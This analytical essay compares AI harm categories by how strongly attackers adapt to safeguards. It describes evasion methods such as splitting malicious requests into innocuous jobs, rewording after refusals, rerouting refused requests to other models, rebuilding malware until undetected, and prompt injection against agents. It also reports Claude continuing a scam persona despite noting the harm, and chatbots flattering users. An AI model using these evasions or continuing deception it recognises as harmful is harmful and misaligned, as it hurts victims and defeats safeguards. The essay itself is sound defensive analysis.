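None of these counts measures adaptation. The closest figure is from Li and colleagues, who found that adversarial prompting worked on a system in only 19 of their 499 incidents. Many of the malicious users may not have needed adversarial prompts, because their tools had no relevant safeguards. But journalists rarely learn how users worded their prompts, so 19 is probably too low.

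### Are harms without an opponent harder to prevent?

Hoffmann argues that unintentional harms are more complex to mitigate than intentional ones. An attacker gives defenders something specific to target, while an unintentional harm may have no single cause and may require several organizations to act. One example is ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Chicago's police began using it in 2016, and over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day. A 2024 evaluation found that officers became slower to reach people who had called 911 and less likely to make an arrest. The harm came from how the police spent their time, so correcting a software error could not have fixed it.

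But a specific target is much less useful if it keeps moving. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of them. Neither the state agency nor the software's supplier noticed until a lawsuit forced them to look. That supports Hoffmann's argument that such causes are hard to find, but the argument leaves out how long a repair lasts. Once somebody corrects the calculation, it should stay correct, since no patient is trying to break it again. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who resold access to Claude in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic closed the operator's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

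### Five questions to ask about a category

Five questions give a better idea of which measures will hold than asking whether anyone means harm:

1. **Does someone gain by getting past the measure?** A fraudster makes money. A patient who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot gains nothing.
2. **Can they see the result and try again?** A chatbot user sees a refusal at once, but a smuggler who loses a shipment may never learn what gave it away.
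3. **Can they reuse or share a success?** If so, one skilled person can do the work for many unskilled ones.
4. **Is there an easy substitute?** Attackers who can switch to another tool have less reason to fight the measure, but blocking them also achieves less.
5. **What share of the people causing the harm adapt?** Even a weak measure can stop the rest.

Anthropic gives an example in which the answer to the first three questions is plainly yes. An AI lab wanted Claude's written reasoning so that it could train its own model on it, which Anthropic tries to prevent. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have given it at least twelve techniques that worked. Anthropic rejected the vast majority of the requests, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

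For the fifth question, the share of people who adapt matters less than the share of harm they cause. If only 2% of scammers adapt but they run the largest operations, they may steal most of the money.

### Cyberattacks

Malware writers can test their code against security software before they use it, and sell or share whatever works. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of those accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malware.

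A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report automated both the testing and the repair of its malware. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognize their tools, because skilled people needed a long time to build new ones. Anthropic warns that a capable group can now replace its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognize them.

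While that group adapted to antivirus software, an Iranian group adapted to Claude itself, using free accounts spread over 16 one-person organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small jobs that looked like ordinary web development.

Closing accounts also has limits. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Closing that account would have punished the victim who owned it.

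Attackers also have substitutes, such as publicly available models that they can run locally. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have the strongest safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but attackers may also have gotten what they needed from weaker models.

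### Scams

Fraud offers the clearest gain, and a few successes can pay for many failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a single scam involving AI that took $25.6 million. In several of the incidents that Li and colleagues reviewed, criminals used deepfakes to impersonate a company's executives.

Fraudsters don't always have to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude wrote in its reasoning that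 the deception was harming someone, but it continued.

The studio focused on getting past the checks that did hinder it. Its apps had a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing them, and the studio varied the code so that the stores wouldn't link one app to another. It also hired people to take video calls, which helped convince suspicious users.

A developer who looked only at attempts to jailbreak the model would have seen no adaptation. Fraudsters adapt to the obstacles to getting the money, which in this case were mainly the app stores and the victims' doubts. The studio also needed to collect payments, so defenders could target those payments, as they did with spam-advertised pharmacies.

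### Influence operations and election deepfakes

People who run fake accounts for political ends can see at once when a platform removes one, and can usually open another. One person in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented stories. A commercial service aimed at Malaysian voters ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and had each behave normally for a while before using it. When Claude refused some of the work, its operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

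Operations can adapt strongly and still fail. Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian operation spread to real communities, and it judged that a Kenyan one, which produced political tweets in batches of 50, hadn't reached any real people. Low reach may matter little to an operator who is paid per post.

Deepfakes of politicians, like copies of the Christchurch video, often spread through people who aren't adapting to countermeasures. A label saying a video is fake can persuade some of them not to share it, but the people who made it can remove the label or post a new version.

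### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

A teenager who uploads a classmate's photo to a "nudify" app doesn't have to get around a safeguard, because the app is designed to make fake nudes. In every such incident where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, its makers had built it on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Hoffmann notes that these incidents surged as the apps became easier to find online, and that the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls.

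Users and app makers therefore call for different measures. Many users may give up if a mainstream image generator refuses their request, or even if the app store doesn't carry a nudify app. The makers have a business to protect and can bring a banned app back under a new name. But they depend on app stores, advertising and payment companies, so defenders have several ways to raise the makers' costs. Hoffmann suggests banning systems whose intended harm is unacceptable.

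People who make sexual images of children have much stronger reasons to hide, and an open-weight model lets them work in private. Hash matching can't catch newly generated images. Developers can make open image models less capable of producing such material by filtering the training data, although offenders may retrain the models. Incident databases are a particularly poor guide to this harm, because offenders trade the images in secret and journalists can't publish them.

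### Attacks on AI agents

An attacker who plants instructions for someone else's agent may not see whether they worked, but can buy the same agent and practise on it. Instructions that work on one copy will often work on others. The attacker's main alternative is to send the user an ordinary phishing email, which may be why real attacks seem to lag behind what researchers can do in tests. Hoffmann found that, as of October 2025, most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that had caused no real harm.

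That record may not be a good guide to the future, because what attackers gain depends on what agents can do. Attackers gain little by taking over an agent that only summarizes articles, but taking over one that can send money is as attractive as breaking into a bank account. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded tools could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Anthropic now lists prompt injection against agents among the methods that opportunistic criminals use.

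Limiting what an agent can do, such as by requiring its user to approve payments, helps because it makes the agent a less rewarding target, even if attackers can still deceive it.

### Age checks and self-harm

Children who want to use an adult chatbot benefit from getting past an age check, know at once whether they have succeeded, and can tell their friends how they did it. If the check only asks for a date of birth, a child can pass by entering an earlier one. Children can also easily switch to an app without a check. Each child puts in little effort compared with a spy or fraudster, but a school full of children can try many methods and needs only one that works.

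Stronger checks also burden some adults. Suppose 5% of a service's users are children, and a system that estimates age from behaviour flags 90% of them and 5% of adults. Out of a million users, it would flag 45,000 children and 47,500 adults, who might then have to show identification. Safer default settings for everyone whose age is uncertain would inconvenience adults less. They would also protect a child who has got past the check but whom the system doesn't yet classify as an adult.

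Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists cases in which chatbots put young people at risk, alongside deepfake crime and networks of scam adverts. The database logged all of these within three months, but they call for very different measures. Most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts aren't trying to evade anything. A few reword requests to get round safeguards, as Adam Raine allegedly did, and the disguised eating-disorder tags on Instagram show that vulnerable people can also share ways round a measure. These attempts usually put little pressure on safeguards, and helping the people who make them matters more than blocking them.

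### False advice, bias and over-reliance

Nobody gains from believing a false answer about a drug or a law. In all but one of the incidents where Li and colleagues linked hallucination to harm to people's rights, someone had presented false information in court. A lawyer who does this can lose the case and face punishment, so lawyers have reason to use a tool that checks whether cited judgments exist. But the same lawyers may hide their use of AI from the court, and some would evade a rule requiring them to disclose it.

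Most biased systems have no opponent either. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a system used in American courts to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Audits that compare error rates between groups can find this kind of bias, and appeals can help people it has already harmed. But an employer who wants to discriminate, or a supplier who would lose sales by failing an audit, may try to pass without changing much. The auditor should then choose the test cases and keep them secret.

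People can over-rely on software even when there are obvious signs that it is wrong. A testing organization used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test on behalf of immigrants to Britain. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before the organization declared a result invalid, yet reviewers agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Anybody who looked at the total should have suspected the software, but the reviewers judged one recording at a time.

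People may also follow a system because disagreeing with it is risky. NarxCare gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but doctors who fear losing their licences rely on it heavily, and some patients with severe pain have struggled to get medication. Training doctors to think more critically would do little about this. They need protection when they have good reason to overrule the score.

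Training can encourage over-reliance too, as when a chatbot learns to flatter its users.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest category to judge because there are few observed attempts and one success could kill an enormous number of people. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of research that could support weapons development, but doesn't claim that any of the scientists involved intended harm.

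In the first, a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application came through the reseller who returned within days of a ban. The reseller's platform served dozens of life scientists and already had a built-in fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The reseller later tested the platform with forbidden requests and counted any that reached Claude as a failure.

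The second case is more encouraging, because classifiers limited what a researcher gained by evading Anthropic's ban on use from their country. The researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and could get help only from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged this help to be mostly clerical.

In two other cases, involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design. The classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and research on venoms and toxins can also lead to painkillers. Anthropic concludes that it can offer such abilities safely only to users it has vetted. It also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A blanket ban would therefore mostly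 block harmless work.

These cases offer good evidence that capable people evade restrictions, but little evidence about how many want to build a weapon. The absence of attacks doesn't settle this either, because even after ten years without one, the true rate could still be as high as about one every three years. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might happen. There is already more evidence for explosives, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* mentions attacks that people planned with the help of AI.

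When an attack could kill many people, a developer has good reason to plan for adaptive opponents even if they are very rare. Suppose a safeguard prevents one attack every 500 years, and each attack would have killed a million people. The safeguard saves 2,000 lives a year on average, although in most people's lifetimes it would appear to do nothing. Invented numbers could justify almost any restriction in this way, so the developer needs evidence that the model would help attackers and that the safeguard would make an attack harder.

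### The categories compared

The strengths in this table are judgements based on the five questions, because nobody has measured pressure the same way across all the categories.

| Harm | Source and strength of pressure | Evidence | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and states: strong | Anthropic describes malware that agents rebuild until it escapes detection | Adaptive tests, account investigations, vetted access, faster security updates |
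| Scams | Fraudsters: strong, but often aimed at stores, banks and victims | Dating apps that changed during store review | Payment and account controls, app-store checks |
| Influence operations and election deepfakes | Organized operators: strong; people who share: weak | One operator with 29 accounts | Detection of coordinated accounts, labels for ordinary sharers |
| Sexual deepfakes | App makers: strong; most users: weak | Li and colleagues traced identified tools to open-source models | Refusals in mainstream tools, bans on purpose-built apps, payment blocks |
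| Child abuse material | Offenders: strong and mostly hidden | Few public data | Filtering of training images, hash matching, police work |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A few skilled people: strong; number unknown | Refused requests sent to another company's model | Narrow classifiers, vetted access, data filtering, laboratory controls |
| Attacks on AI agents | Third parties: moderate and probably growing | Hoffmann found mostly experiments | Limits on what agents can do, user approval for payments |
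| Minors evading age checks | Many children, each making little effort: moderate | Mainly reasoning from incentives | Safer defaults, checks based on several signals |
| Self-harm | A minority of users: weak | Reworded requests and disguised tags | Supportive replies, attention to earlier messages, human help |
| False medical or legal advice | Users: almost none; training can favour guessing | Invented material in court filings | Citation checks, random audits, credit for admitting doubt |
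| Bias | Usually none, except from those who want to pass an audit unfairly | Errors in care hours and risk scores | Comparisons between groups, secret test cases, appeals |
| Over-reliance | Users: none; flattery and liability can encourage it | Reviewers who accepted implausible results | Planted errors, review of totals, protection for those who overrule the AI |

### Categories with both kinds of user

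Different people can cause the same harm, which a single label such as "strong" can obscure. TikTok's automated moderation may remove a harmless post by mistake, or because hostile users have agreed to report it together, as Hoffmann says right-wing trolls did to creators from minority groups. An appeal can restore the post in either case, and after an honest mistake that may be enough. But trolls can report the next post too, and TikTok's penalties grow as reports accumulate, so TikTok also needs to discount reports from people who seem to be acting together.

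A developer can estimate how many users are adaptive opponents by tracking what users do after a refusal. Suppose reviewers follow 1,000 refused requests and find that 850 users stop, 120 explain a harmless purpose and 30 disguise the same request. Tightening the filter would mainly affect the 120, while the 30 would probably try another disguise. It might be better to answer more of the users who explain their purpose and investigate the accounts that keep changing disguise.

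The estimate would be rough, because some of the 850 may have gone to another chatbot and a skilled attacker can give a convincing explanation. The 30 may also do far more damage than everyone else, so their number alone shouldn't decide how much effort they deserve.

### Attackers nobody sees

This evidence may understate the pressure from attackers, because it leaves out those who succeed unnoticed. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic could stop the design work but not the surveillance, and it can't see what the system does now. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation only after OpenAI told it about similar activity on its own platform.

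Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are its most notable and novel, and aren't typical of misuse. Such reports probably make attackers seem fewer and, on average, more skilled than they are. Anthropic said in its August 2025 report that its cases likely reflected patterns across all leading models, but other companies would have to publish comparable figures to confirm that.

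Two companies could estimate the number of unseen operations by comparing their lists. Say one has found 40 operations, the other has found 20, and ten appear on both lists. The first company has found half of the operations on the second's list. If it has also found half of all operations, the total is about 80. The two companies have found 50 of these, so about 30 remain unseen. This assumes that the companies find operations independently. An operator who hides well from one will probably hide well from the other, so the true number is likely to be higher.

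The objection doesn't apply equally to every category. A developer can answer the first four of the five questions without knowing how many attackers have gone unnoticed, because those questions concern what people can gain and do. There could plausibly be many undetected fraudsters, since fraud is profitable, but it is much less plausible that many people are secretly trying to make a chatbot give them the wrong dose of their own medicine.

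AI failures that involve no opponent go unseen too. Booth (2026) reports that recorded AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Someone who follows bad medical advice from an AI and gets worse may blame the illness, so the case never appears in those figures. Hidden cases therefore don't show that opponents cause a larger share of harm than the counts suggest. Random audits can find many of these mistakes.
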